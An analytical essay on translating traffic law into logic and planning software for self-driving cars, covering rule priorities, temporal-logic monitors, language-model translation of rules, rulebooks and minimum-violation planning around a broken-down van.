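Prakken's worked example uses three slightly simplified Dutch rules. Article 3 requires drivers on a public road to keep to the rightmost lane. Article 13 lifts that duty in a traffic jam on a motorway. Article 82 requires drivers to do what an authorised official indicates.

One method keeps the three rules unchanged and ranks them. Article 82 outranks the other two because another article gives officials' instructions priority, and Article 13 outranks Article 3 because it is more specific. In a traffic jam, Articles 3 and 13 conflict, so Article 13 takes priority and the driver may choose a lane. If an officer then waves her into the right-hand lane, Article 82 takes priority and she must go there.

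The other method rewrites the rules so that they no longer need priorities. It adds the condition "and there is no exception to this rule" to each rule and lists what counts as an exception.

| Rule | Result if no exception holds | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3, on a public road | Keep to the rightmost lane | A motorway traffic jam; an official directs the driver out of that lane |
| Article 13, in a motorway jam | No duty to keep to that lane | An official directs the driver into that lane |

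A final step, called predicate completion, adds the condition that the listed exceptions are the only ones. Without it, a program that found no traffic jam and no officer could not conclude that Article 3 applies, because an unlisted exception might exist.

Compiled rules are easier to connect to a design. If an engineer wants the car to pick the fastest lane in a traffic jam, she can link that policy to Article 13 and its exceptions, and a reviewer can see all the conditions in one place. But a new high-ranking rule may add an exception to every rule below it, so one new provision in a code of 100 rules could require up to 100 changes. Prakken therefore recommends that people write the version with priorities, which follows the structure of the law, and use a program to compile it.

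His own example supports that advice. The printed version makes an exception to Article 13 when an official directs the driver *out of* the rightmost lane. This looks like a slip, because Article 13 conflicts with an instruction to move into that lane, not out of it. If a specialist can make this mistake with three rules, engineers should not compile a whole traffic code by hand.

### The Highway Code as a program

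Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the British Highway Code and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language for logical inference. Their program advises a car but does not control it. The car reports what it believes about the scene, what it intends to do, and whether the situation is an emergency. The program finds every rule whose conditions are all in that report and returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" or "should". For instance, in seriously reduced visibility, the car must turn on its headlights and should turn on its fog lights.

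The researchers had to interpret the Code before they could write any logic. They left out rule 94, which concerns tinted glasses, because software doesn't wear glasses. They were interpreting the rule by its purpose, but someone else could have taken the same purpose as a reason to keep the camera lenses clear. McLachlan and colleagues raise a similar question about rule 161, the instruction to use mirrors. A car with rear-facing sensors can see behind it without mirrors, but a literal translation would require them. They also ask who should take over the driver's duty to make sure that children wear seat belts. The car could check the belts and refuse to drive, or the duty could pass to an adult passenger, and either answer can be written in logic, but the choice between them can't be made by logic alone.

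Some terms also remain vague after translation. In the Code, "seriously reduced" visibility generally means that a driver cannot see for more than 100 metres. The Prolog rule just has a condition called "visibility seriously reduced", so although its logic is exact, the car's perception software has to determine whether the condition is true.

Collenette and colleagues did not program the ranking of officers above signs and signs above ordinary rules. Their program also does not check whether the actions it recommends conflict, so the car has to resolve conflicts itself. They suggest that this is straightforward when only one of two conflicting actions is labelled "must". The car would therefore wait behind the broken-down van under a code without Britain's exception. But the labels show which rules have legal force, which is a poor guide to how much harm breaking them would do.

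### Rules about time

Many traffic rules concern the order of events. Overtaking, for example, means being behind a car, then beside it, then in front. Temporal logic can express such sequences because it adds the operators *always* (□), *eventually* (◇), *next* (○) and *until* (U) to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used these operators for German rules on dual carriageways. One rule forbids a driver to speed up while another vehicle is overtaking her. For her car *i* and another car *j*, they wrote it as

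*□ ( right(i, j) ∧ near(i, j) ⟹ ¬ acc(i) )*

The formula means that at every moment, if car *i* is to the right of car *j* and near it, then car *i* is not accelerating. When the formula was applied to recorded traffic, "near" meant closer than 3 metres, and "accelerating" meant gaining speed at more than 0.5 m/s².

The formula is too broad. In dense traffic, German law lets the right-hand lane move faster than the left. A driver on the right who speeds up past a slower car violates the formula, although nobody is overtaking her. Adding the condition that car *j* is faster would fix this case, but it would also exempt a driver who sped up enough to match the car overtaking her, which the rule is supposed to forbid. A better version would use *until* to require that, once car *j* has started to pass, car *i* does not accelerate until car *j* is in front or its driver has given up.

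Software can turn such a formula into a monitor that checks a drive and reports each violation. Esterle and colleagues ran theirs on recordings of human drivers at merging lanes in Germany and China. German drivers were too close to the car in front about 8 per cent of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4 per cent. Roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind.

The researchers also used the recordings to test the formulas. A violation rate close to 100 per cent would probably mean that the formula was wrong, and they did find errors this way. A rate of 25 per cent is harder to interpret, because either the drivers were careless or the formula required more room than the law does.

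Formalising the rules also exposed a gap in the German code. Traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane have to let the others in one by one. The code does not state that the merging rule is an exception to the right of way, so a program that contained both rules would have no answer, as with the Dutch rules on giving way before 2002. Prakken had suggested that lawmakers could use formal versions to test their drafts, which might catch gaps like this one.

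Manas and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, a related language that measures by how much a driver satisfies or violates a rule. If the required gap is 50 metres, a driver at 49 metres misses it by 1 metre and a driver at 10 metres misses it by 40. Plain temporal logic treats the two drivers alike. Such measures matter to engineers who rank rules by priority and let a car break a minor one slightly. Researchers have also used theorem provers, programs that check each step of a mathematical proof, to verify rules such as the one on following distance. Such a proof can guarantee that a car following the formal rule will avoid certain outcomes, but only under the proof's assumptions, such as how hard the brakes work.

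### Permission to overtake in Queensland

Defeasible deontic logic is closer to how lawyers think. It is "deontic" because it distinguishes what a driver must, must not and may do, and "defeasible" because a rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms into Formal Representations* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, eds., 2022) includes an attempt by Bhuiyan and colleagues to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia.

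Rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless she has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. Their version has three parts:

1. Overtaking is prohibited.
2. If the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely, overtaking is permitted.
3. The second rule is stronger than the first.

Without the third part, the logic would yield no conclusion about a driver with a clear view, because two equally strong rules would contradict each other. A legal adviser can just report that the law is unsettled, but a car at 80 km/h will do something in the next second whether or not its logic yields a conclusion. Its engineers therefore also need a rule for when the other rules give no answer.

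Rule 141 forbids overtaking on the left, which in Queensland is the side nearer the kerb, with exceptions. One allows it if the other vehicle is stationary and the driver can pass safely on that side. The printed encoding, however, allows this only if the driver can pass safely in a marked lane, a condition that the statute attaches to a different exception. On a road without lane markings, a car following this encoding could not pass a stationary vehicle on the left, even where the law allows it. The error is easy to make because the phrases are similar, and a program that checks only for contradictions would not detect it.

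To evaluate the encoding, Bhuiyan and colleagues built a program that classified 40 overtaking manoeuvres as legal or illegal, five in each of eight traffic scenarios. In each scenario, they designed two manoeuvres to be clearly legal or illegal and three to fall near the program's thresholds. Ordinary drivers and experts then judged the same manoeuvres. Their judgements matched the program's results 84 per cent of the time in the clear cases and 59 per cent of the time in the borderline cases.

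With only two possible verdicts, guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. The researchers say the low figure confirms that the borderline cases were borderline, but it could also mean that people consistently draw the line somewhere else. The 84 per cent is more troubling, because about one verdict in six differed in cases that the researchers had designed to be clear. They acknowledge that agreement with drivers does not establish that the encoding is legally correct, since in Australia only the courts can settle what a statute means.

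### Choosing a number

"Can safely overtake" has no precise meaning until someone attaches numbers to it, and choosing those numbers means interpreting the rule. The German rule on following distance illustrates this well because everyone agrees about its purpose. A driver must normally leave enough space to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly.

If both cars travel at speed *v*, the driver behind reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at rate *a*, and the car ahead brakes at rate *b*, the gap she needs is at least

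*d = vt + v²/2a − v²/2b*

as long as she brakes no harder than the car ahead. The table gives the gap at 100 km/h under several readings of "enough".

| Reading | Gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| Half the speedometer reading, in metres (a German rule of thumb) | 50 m |
| Two seconds behind the car ahead | 56 m |
| Both brake equally, reaction time 0.5 s | 14 m |
| Both brake equally, reaction time 1 s | 28 m |
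| Car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², follower at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s | 30 m |
| Car ahead stops dead, follower brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s | 78 m |

The last row depends on how the rule is read. Esterle and colleagues quote an English translation in which the vehicle ahead "suddenly slows down or stops", but the German text mentions only sudden braking. A car that hits a fallen tree stops suddenly, so an engineer working from the translation might well plan for that case.

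A 14-metre gap is arguably enough for a self-driving car with fast reactions to avoid a collision, provided that its brakes are as good as those of the car ahead. The choice of gap also affects traffic flow. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane at 100 km/h could carry about 5,300 of them an hour with 14-metre gaps, but only about 1,650 with two-second gaps. The purpose of avoiding rear-end collisions rules out gaps that are too short under the assumed conditions, but it does not determine which conditions to assume or how much road capacity to give up in case the assumptions are wrong.

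Esterle and colleagues used a reaction time of one second. They found many more violations than an earlier study had, and attribute the difference to including the reaction time. So whether a driver counted as breaking the law depended partly on a choice the researchers made.

Their other thresholds have equally varied origins. German law requires drivers to be "substantially" faster than the vehicles they overtake. A court had set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h, and the researchers applied it to cars because they had no better figure. They found no legal figure for "dense traffic" that a self-driving car could use, so they counted a car as being in dense traffic if at least eight others were within 20 metres. These choices are reasonable for research, but nobody with legal authority made them.

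In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti tested whether the problem arises even with speed limits, where the law already gives a number. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers. Each programmer, working alone, wrote software to detect violations and issue mock tickets. One group had instructions to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group worked from a detailed specification that someone with legal expertise had reviewed.

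The number of tickets for the same drive ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. The specification only reduced the differences among the programmers who were given it. The programmers agreed about the speeds and the limits, but they still had to decide what counted as one offence and how much excess to tolerate. If a sensor takes one reading a second, a driver who spends ten minutes at 57 mph in a 55 mph zone might get no tickets, one ticket or 600.

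The experiment concerned enforcement, so it does not show how much the 52 programmers would have differed in programming a car to drive. Most would presumably have kept the car under the speed limit. But the experiment is good evidence that programmers still have decisions to make when a statute gives an exact number, even if they are told to follow either its letter or its intent.

### The congruence problem

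A developer can avoid choosing a single number by formalising each rule twice, as Westhofen and colleagues did for German motorway rules. One version identifies cases in which the driver certainly complies, and the other identifies cases in which she certainly does not. At 100 km/h, for example, a developer might treat any gap over 78 metres as certainly enough and any gap under 14 metres as certainly too short. For gaps in between, the software reports the result as unknown. This avoids the false precision of a single threshold, but the car still has to choose a gap.

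The team worked with a law firm, a car manufacturer and a software company. They found more than 160 relevant rules and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only defined terms. Of the more than 600 terms in the rules, fewer than 60 were not completely formalised, but these left 38 per cent of the 111 rules incomplete. About half of the unfinished terms were vague legal concepts. The rule on following distance contains one, "generally", which allows for exceptions such as vehicles in a convoy without listing them.

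The larger difficulty, which they call the congruence problem, is ensuring that each word has the same meaning in the software as it does for a legal expert. They treat the meaning of a word as the set of things it applies to. Two people's interpretations are congruent if these sets are identical for every word they share. A lawyer and an engineer may both accept the sentence "keep a sufficient distance from the vehicle ahead" and only later discover that they disagree about "vehicle". If the engineer trained the detection software on pictures of wheeled road vehicles, and the lawyer's definition includes rail vehicles, the car may follow a tram too closely.

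A lawyer explains the traffic rule to a requirements engineer, who writes instructions for programmers. Testers then check the programmers' work against their own understanding of the rule. A word's meaning can change at each step. In the Queensland encoding, the meaning of "marked lane" changed in a single step.

Westhofen and colleagues propose building complicated terms out of simpler ones that everybody already agrees on, and keeping records so that engineers can trace mistakes to the definitions that caused them. Their practical aim is that a legal expert would agree whenever the software classifies a manoeuvre as lawful. They do not expect a perfect match with the law, and accept that the software may wrongly reject some lawful manoeuvres. This is sensible for overtaking, where a mistaken refusal usually causes a short delay, but less suitable where the refusal is itself dangerous,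 as when a car does not move aside for an ambulance.

Their method also assumes that legal experts agree with each other, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If one lawyer reads the solid line as a ban on overtaking and another as protection against head-on collisions, the software can match only one of them. Even if both lawyers give the same verdict in every test scenario, the developer may discover their disagreement only when a broken-down van blocks the lane.

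### Translation by language models

People have done most of this translation by hand, which is slow and must be repeated when the law changes. Two papers from 2026 use large language models instead.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested whether a language model could turn 20 traffic rules into Prolog. The rules come from German court decisions about the solid white line and show how detailed the law on one road marking can become. A driver must not cross the line to pass a car that has stopped to turn left, or to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. Her load may stick out over the line if it is properly stowed, would otherwise endanger traffic on her right, and does not endanger oncoming traffic. A pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane, which supports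 the view that the line protects people who rely on it.

The researchers had the model work in four stages:

1. It identifies who is acting, what the rule forbids or allows, the conditions and exceptions, and any facts that the rule takes for granted.
2. It describes the traffic scene in ordinary language.
3. It converts the description into logical conditions and explains them.
4. It produces the finished Prolog rule.

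This method translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. The same model, GPT-4.1, translated 12 correctly when given the plain rules with 19 worked examples, and 11 when given the rules in simplified English with as many examples. A three-rule advantage is too small to show that the four stages helped, particularly since the method failed on two rules that at least one of the other approaches got right. The model dates from 2025, so its errors are weak evidence about what newer models can do.

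One of the model's translations that the researchers rated among the best forbids using the oncoming lane to overtake across a solid white line. The rule applies only if both the driver and the vehicle she overtakes are "driving on" the same lane. Taken literally, it doesn't cover overtaking a broken-down van, because the van isn't driving. Another rule in the set forbids crossing the line at all, so a car following all the rules would still stop. But the gap seems unintended, both in the translation and in the grading.

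The model also left vague terms undefined, producing conditions such as "safe distance" without a number. Zin and colleagues consider this faithful to the law but accept that it limits what a car can do with the result. Because Prolog lacks operators for time, the model tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a fixed prohibition. It captured many exceptions that began with "unless", but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules should take precedence.

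Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, work on a larger scale and produce structured instructions instead of logical formulas. They divided Chinese traffic laws into 310 provisions and described road scenes with 227 labels, such as "T-intersection". For each label, they trained a short string of numbers that helps a small language model, Qwen3-8B, identify provisions that concern that kind of scene. On the road, the system retrieves a provision only if every label attached to it fits the scene. The model then sorts the retrieved requirements into things the car must do and must not do.

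Without this training, the model found nearly all the labels that applied to a provision but added many that did not, so only 19 per cent of the labels it assigned were right. For instance, it would label a provision that mentioned traffic lights as a junction rule even if the text did not restrict it to junctions. With the training, 76 per cent of the labels it assigned were right, and it still found 95 per cent of the labels that applied.

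The researchers then compared the system's instructions with ones people had written for 896 combinations of labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.73 for required behaviour and 0.77 for prohibited behaviour, while the best alternatives scored 0.36 and 0.39. The paper reports gains of 36.9 and 38.2 per cent, but these are percentage points, and the scores roughly doubled. However, the scale measures how many words the two texts share. "Change lanes to the left" and "change lanes to the right" share most of their words, so a high score does not guarantee that an instruction is legally correct.

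A field test gives better evidence that the approach is useful. Jian and colleagues installed their monitor in 20 self-driving systems at a Chinese competition, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated vehicles. According to the monitor, 85 per cent of the systems crossed lane markings illegally and more than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles. The researchers report that experts verified all of the monitor's findings. They leave for later work the question of when danger justifies breaking a rule.

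### Exceptions that nobody has written

Prakken considers the problem of conflicting rules with known priorities essentially solved, and the Dutch and Queensland examples support him, apart from some slips. The harder problem is that a logical system can apply the exceptions it contains but cannot detect when a new one is needed. Predicate completion makes this limit explicit by treating the list of exceptions as complete, so the program must infer that anything not on the list is not an exception.

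A developer could add a general exception, such as "unless following the rule would cause danger", and the Dutch general duty clause has much the same effect. Such an exception is easy to express in logic, but a program then has to decide in every scene whether it applies, and Prakken judges that classification task too big for rule-based methods.

He also considers whether a car could reason from past court decisions, as some legal software does. That software helps lawyers find arguments for opposing sides, whereas a car needs one reliable answer about how to drive. Dutch courts have also decided too few relevant cases, and too inconsistently, for a program to learn a stable pattern.

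He replies that a car needs only a policy that complies with vague terms, not their full legal meaning. Government and industry could agree on standards that translate a vague term into specific behaviour, perhaps based on the guidelines insurers use to settle liability among themselves. For example, a standard could require self-driving cars to stay two seconds behind the car ahead in normal conditions and further back on a wet road. A court might accept a shorter distance, but nobody would have to define every distance that counts as "sufficient".

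Prakken expects more difficulty with the general duty clause, which forbids obstruction as well as danger. A standard is also a rule, so like any other rule it will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss some it should cover. Its advantage is that people with different interests can examine the choice beforehand, which nobody outside the company can do when a programmer picks a number alone.

A standard could even help with the van where the law already has a vague exception. According to one of the German decisions that Zin and colleagues used, a driver may cross a solid line "only in exceptional cases". Officials and developers could agree that a broken-down vehicle is such a case if the car's sensors have a long enough view ahead. If passing takes six seconds at 20 km/h and oncoming traffic does 50 km/h, the car and an oncoming vehicle together cover about 117 metres in that time, so the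 standard might require 150 metres of empty lane. Engineers could write this in any of the logics above, and every car could apply it in the same way. But this standard would not cover other obstacles, such as a cow lying in the lane.

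## Ranking rules and weighing them against each other

A self-driving car can get past a cow in its lane without a specific rule for cows if its designers have ranked the traffic rules by importance. The planning software compares possible paths and, if every path breaks some rule, chooses the one that breaks the less important rules. Designers hope this will save them from writing out every exception beforehand, which Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, call "cumbersome and often intractable".

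### Constraints and costs

A planner can treat a traffic rule as a hard constraint, which removes every path that breaks the rule, or as a penalty, which adds points to those paths. Since the planner chooses the path with the fewest points, it may still break a rule treated as a penalty if the alternatives have more points.

The Stanford engineers Thornton, Pan, Erlien and Gerdes, who published *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* in 2017, worked on whether to treat a traffic rule as a constraint or a cost. They considered an obstacle that takes up half a lane beside a double line. In New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?*, Thornton explains that if the line is a "very harsh, strict constraint", the car has to stop completely. If the line is a cost, the car might move well into the other lane, or it might cross the line as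 little as possible and pass very close to the obstacle, which she says would be very uncomfortable for the passenger on that side.

If a designer penalises every centimetre a vehicle crosses over the line, the vehicle will pass close to the obstacle. But if the line is there to prevent head-on collisions and the other lane is empty, crossing another half-metre adds little danger, while passing close leaves no room if someone steps out from behind the obstacle. The penalty keeps the breach of the rule's wording small but may make the manoeuvre more dangerous.

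### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. They define a rule as a function *r* that gives each possible outcome *x* a number *r(x)*. The number is zero if the outcome fully complies with the rule, and larger the worse the violation. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else on the road.

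A rule for a 45 km/h limit could score a drive 0 if it stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. Once the car had broken the limit, slowing down would not lower the score. If the rule instead measures how long the car is above 45 km/h, or multiplies that time by the excess speed, the car will keep any violation short and small. A rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision will still brake.

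A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. The order can be partial, so designers may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranking rule that *x* violates less.

Suppose a stationary vehicle leaves just enough room for a car to squeeze past without leaving its lane. Censi and colleagues give the highest rank to a rule against being blocked. Below it they put two rules, one on staying in lane and one on keeping a minimum distance from obstacles, and they do not rank these two against each other. A rule favouring short paths comes last. Stopping is therefore worse than squeezing past or crossing the lane boundary, but the rulebook does not determine which of those two is better. The car squeezes past if a developer ranks the lane rule higher, and crosses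 the boundary if the developer ranks the distance rule higher. Censi and colleagues obtained both behaviours from the planner for nuTonomy's research car.

A developer can refine a rulebook in three ways: by ranking two previously unranked rules, by merging rules of equal rank into one (for instance, by adding their scores with chosen weights), or by adding a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference set by the original rulebook. A country could therefore publish a short rulebook, and manufacturers could fill in the details without reversing its preferences.

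For rules of equal rank, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares the worst score on each path instead of adding the scores, so a path whose worst violation is 0.1 beats one whose worst is 0.4. Several small violations then count for no more than the worst of them, whereas under addition they can outweigh a single serious one.

### Minimum-violation planning

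Minimum-violation planning searches for the path that breaks the rules least, given their priorities. If every rule is ranked against every other, the planner compares paths on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if the paths tie.

Halder and colleagues use this kind of planning as a fallback. The car first looks for a path that satisfies every rule, and may then try to repair one that almost does. If both attempts fail, it looks for the path that violates the rules least. Because the car would then be breaking a rule on purpose, they want a remote operator or a checking program to approve the path, much as German law has a technical supervisor release a manoeuvre. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

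Their running example is a broken-down vehicle that a car cannot pass without leaving its lane. They rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in lane third, and measure each violation in whole steps.

| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Out of lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
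| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score is 32 times the collision step, plus 4 times the progress step, plus the lane step. The lane step never exceeds 3, so no amount of driving out of lane can outweigh a single step of lost progress. A strict ranking is therefore equivalent to a weighted sum with weights far enough apart, as long as violations are measured in steps.

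The car passes the obstacle because the designers ranked making progress above staying in the lane. If they reversed the order of the two rules, the car would take the path that stays in the lane.

Using steps also keeps a trivial difference on an important rule from determining the choice of path, as it can in a strict ranking. Under a strict ranking, a path that violates the top rule by 3.005 and the second rule by 100 beats one that violates them by 3.006 and 2. Halder and colleagues would put 3.005 and 3.006 in the same step, so the choice would depend on the second rule. They suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h might count as the same violation, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as a much worse one.

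The disadvantage is that within a step, the planner may violate an important rule slightly more to satisfy a minor one. Halder and colleagues measured this on 10,000 randomly generated problems and found that the unnecessary violation shrank as they used more steps. Each problem involved only a single number that moves up and down, so the results show that the mathematics works but not that the car drives well.

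Even with a sensible ranking, the search for the best driving plan can go wrong. The usual method finds the best result for the top rule, holds that result fixed, and then moves down the list. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compared this with a new method on 150 driving scenarios, and the two tied in 117. But in two scenarios the usual method got stuck on a poor solution for the lane rule, which the lower-ranked rules could not undo, and the car left the road and stopped.

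### The van in numbers

Suppose the recovery truck for the broken-down van will take two hours and the code has no exception for passing. Passing puts the car across the line for 6 seconds and delays it by 10 seconds.

| | Collision | Time across the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 s | 7,200 s |
| Pass | 0 | 6 s | 10 s |

Neither strict order is acceptable on its own. If the line ranks above delay, the car waits, because 0 is less than 6 and the planner never compares the delays. It would wait even if the delay were a week. If delay ranks above the line, the car passes, but it would also drive down the wrong side of the road past a queue at a red light to save 20 seconds.

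A weighted sum can distinguish between these cases. If each second of delay adds 1 penalty point and each second across the line adds *w* points, passing adds *6w + 10* points and waiting adds one point for every second until the truck arrives.

| *w* | Cost of passing | Truck arrives in 20 minutes (waiting costs 1,200) | Truck arrives in two hours (waiting costs 7,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 610 | Pass | Pass |
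| 500 | 3,010 | Wait | Pass |
| 1,500 | 9,010 | Wait | Wait |

The answer flips when *w* is about 1,198 for a two-hour delay and about 198 for a 20-minute delay. A traffic code contains no such number, and a designer who tuned *w* on 20-minute breakdowns might be surprised by what the car does in a longer one. Halder and colleagues also find that weights in general are highly dependent on the scenario and easy to misinterpret.

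The truck's arrival time is also unknown, and the planner may not look far enough ahead for it to matter. The planner in *Lexicographic Descent* looks 4 seconds ahead, so the penalty for waiting never appears to exceed 4 points, and the car stays where it is at any weight in the table. Repeating the calculation a moment later gives the same result, so the car can wait for two hours. A designer has to add an estimate of the delay beyond those 4 seconds, perhaps based on how long the van has already stood there with its hazard lights on.

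Both approaches have so far applied the same penalty for crossing the line whether or not anyone could be coming. If the line is meant to prevent head-on collisions, the penalty should depend on how much of the oncoming lane the car can see. A car passing at 5 m/s needs about 113 metres of clear road when oncoming traffic is travelling at 50 km/h, and 147 metres when it is travelling at 70 km/h, before any safety margin. A requirement of 150 metres would cover both cases.

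A designer could then split the solid-line rule in two and rank the parts separately:

1. Do not collide.
2. Do not enter the oncoming lane with less than 150 metres of clear view. The violation is the number of metres missing.
3. Do not wait more than two minutes behind an obstruction. The violation is the excess time.
4. Do not cross the solid line. The violation is the time spent across it.

| Scene | Violations if the car waits | Violations if the car passes | Result |
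|---|---|---|---|
| Van, 200 m of clear view | Rule 3, by 7,080 s | Rule 4, by 6 s | Pass |
| Van at a blind bend, 60 m of clear view | Rule 3, by 7,080 s | Rule 2, by 90 m, and rule 4, by 6 s | Wait |
| Queue at a red light, 200 m of clear view | None | Rule 4, by 6 s | Wait |

This gives the right answer in all three scenes. The second rule expresses the purpose of the line, and the fourth still gives some weight to the law's wording, so the car doesn't cross an empty road merely because crossing would be harmless. The ranking resembles what Schauer calls a presumption, and the two-minute threshold determines how strong that presumption is.

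This ranking does not make passing lawful where the code has no exception. It also fails if the line has another purpose, such as protecting a hidden driveway, because 200 metres of clear view would not make crossing safe there.

At the bend, waiting may endanger the queue. An outcome in a rulebook includes everyone's movements, so the first rule could also count collisions between other vehicles. The planner would then have to predict a lorry it can't yet see.

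### What people prefer

Designers can rank the rules themselves or infer a ranking from what people consider good driving. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) examined how well the two approaches agree. The researchers, mostly from the self-driving company Motional, created 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 drives through them. They showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk videos of two drives through the same scenario and asked which was more reasonable. Sixty-five people, who all reported driving more than 20,000 miles in North America, made 40,560 judgements about 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

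Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these judgements. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists came first, then avoiding collisions with vehicles, then staying on the drivable part of the road. Driving on the correct side ranked above keeping a distance from other vehicles. The rulebook left 118 of the pairs unranked. On the rest, its ranking matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9 per cent of the time.

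That is a respectable result, because people also disagreed with each other, and the median participant matched the overall preference 84.1 per cent of the time. A random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, reached 82.3 per cent after training on the judgements, but it is much harder to explain. In one pair, the trained model rated hitting a pedestrian as preferable to hitting a vehicle, while 29 of 34 people chose the reverse. The rulebook prevents that error because it ranks no other violation above hitting a pedestrian.

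Another pair is more relevant to the van. The car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right in one drive and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. The rulebook ranked the first drive higher, but all 14 people who judged the pair chose the second. Helou and colleagues suggest the planner could ignore a violation of a higher rule if the violation is below a threshold learned from data.

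In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested a newer rulebook on the same judgements. Its 19 rules are grouped by priority, with safety first, then keeping to the road and the correct side. Without its rules on progress and comfort, which the data could not test, the rulebook matched the crowd's judgements 80.9 per cent of the time with no training. When they required only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side, the rulebook's preferred option changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points.

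They also used their rulebook to test two driving programs in simulation, one that followed a given path and one trained by trial and error. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 77 and 99 per cent of runs broke at least one rule. The figures are high partly because a search program was looking for failures and the rules include minor ones. Neither driving program used a rulebook to plan, so the test shows that a rulebook can detect violations, but not whether it can prevent them.

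The studies provide little evidence of how long people would want a car to wait. None of the 14 rules in the Reasonable Crowd study concerns progress, and its designers say viewers find speed hard to judge from a simulation. The scenarios had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users did not react to the car. Chang and colleagues put progress near the bottom of their default order, well below staying on the correct side of the road. Their car would therefore wait behind the van for as long as the truck took, and the 80.9 per cent agreement is no evidence that people would approve of the wait.

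### One order for every road

A fixed order commits the car to one guess about what each rule is for and how much that purpose matters, which may work on most roads but not all. In one Reasonable Crowd scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. Chang and colleagues' default order makes the car swerve to give them more room, but most people wanted it to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem and a sudden swerve would be harder to predict.

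Chang and colleagues reply that the order can change with the situation. An ambulance on an emergency call could put progress above staying on the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes could prioritise keeping its distance more than usual. When they chose the best order of groups for each scenario, agreement with the crowd rose from 81 to 86 per cent. Some of that gain was inevitable, since they appear to have used the same judgements to choose the orders and to score them, but it still suggests that people's priorities depend on the scene.

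If the car can rank its rules in several orders, it needs another rule for when to use each order, and that rule can also be too broad or too narrow. Grouping rules at least keeps the number of possible orders manageable, because 19 separate rules have more than 10³⁵.

Censi and colleagues instead leave much of the order open. Local regulators and developers can fill the gaps by refining the order, but they cannot correct mistakes in it, because refinement is guaranteed never to reverse an existing preference. If a national order ranks two rules the wrong way round, a city would have to ask the national authority to change it.

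### The price of other people's risk

A weighted sum can let enough convenience for others justify endangering one person. Suppose the van is at the blind bend, and passing it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing an oncoming driver. A designer values a life at a billion seconds of delay, or about 32 years, so that risk counts as 100,000 seconds. If 10 people are stuck behind the van for two hours, they lose 72,000 seconds in total, and the car waits. If 20 people are stuck, they lose 144,000, and the car pulls out. Passing is equally dangerous to the oncoming driver in both cases, but the car's decision changes because more people are waiting.

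The designers of rulebooks reply that safety should rank above everything else, so that saving time never justifies a collision. That works if the planner simply predicts whether a path will end in a collision. But it can only estimate probabilities, and pulling out to pass the van, even with 200 metres of clear view, is slightly more likely to end in a head-on crash than staying put. A planner that ranked paths by their exact probability of a collision would therefore never pass the van.

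Designers therefore have to decide how small a risk the planner may ignore. Like a weight, that threshold is a judgement about how much danger other people should accept. Its important advantage over a weight is that a longer queue cannot justify a risk above the threshold. A threshold is also easier to debate in public, since people can understand "at least 150 metres of clear view" without knowing what a cost function is.

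The order can also favour the company that writes it. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It cannot stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the other lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake and it hits more gently. If the rulebook ranks collisions that are the car's fault as worse than those others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle on the wrong side at a higher speed.

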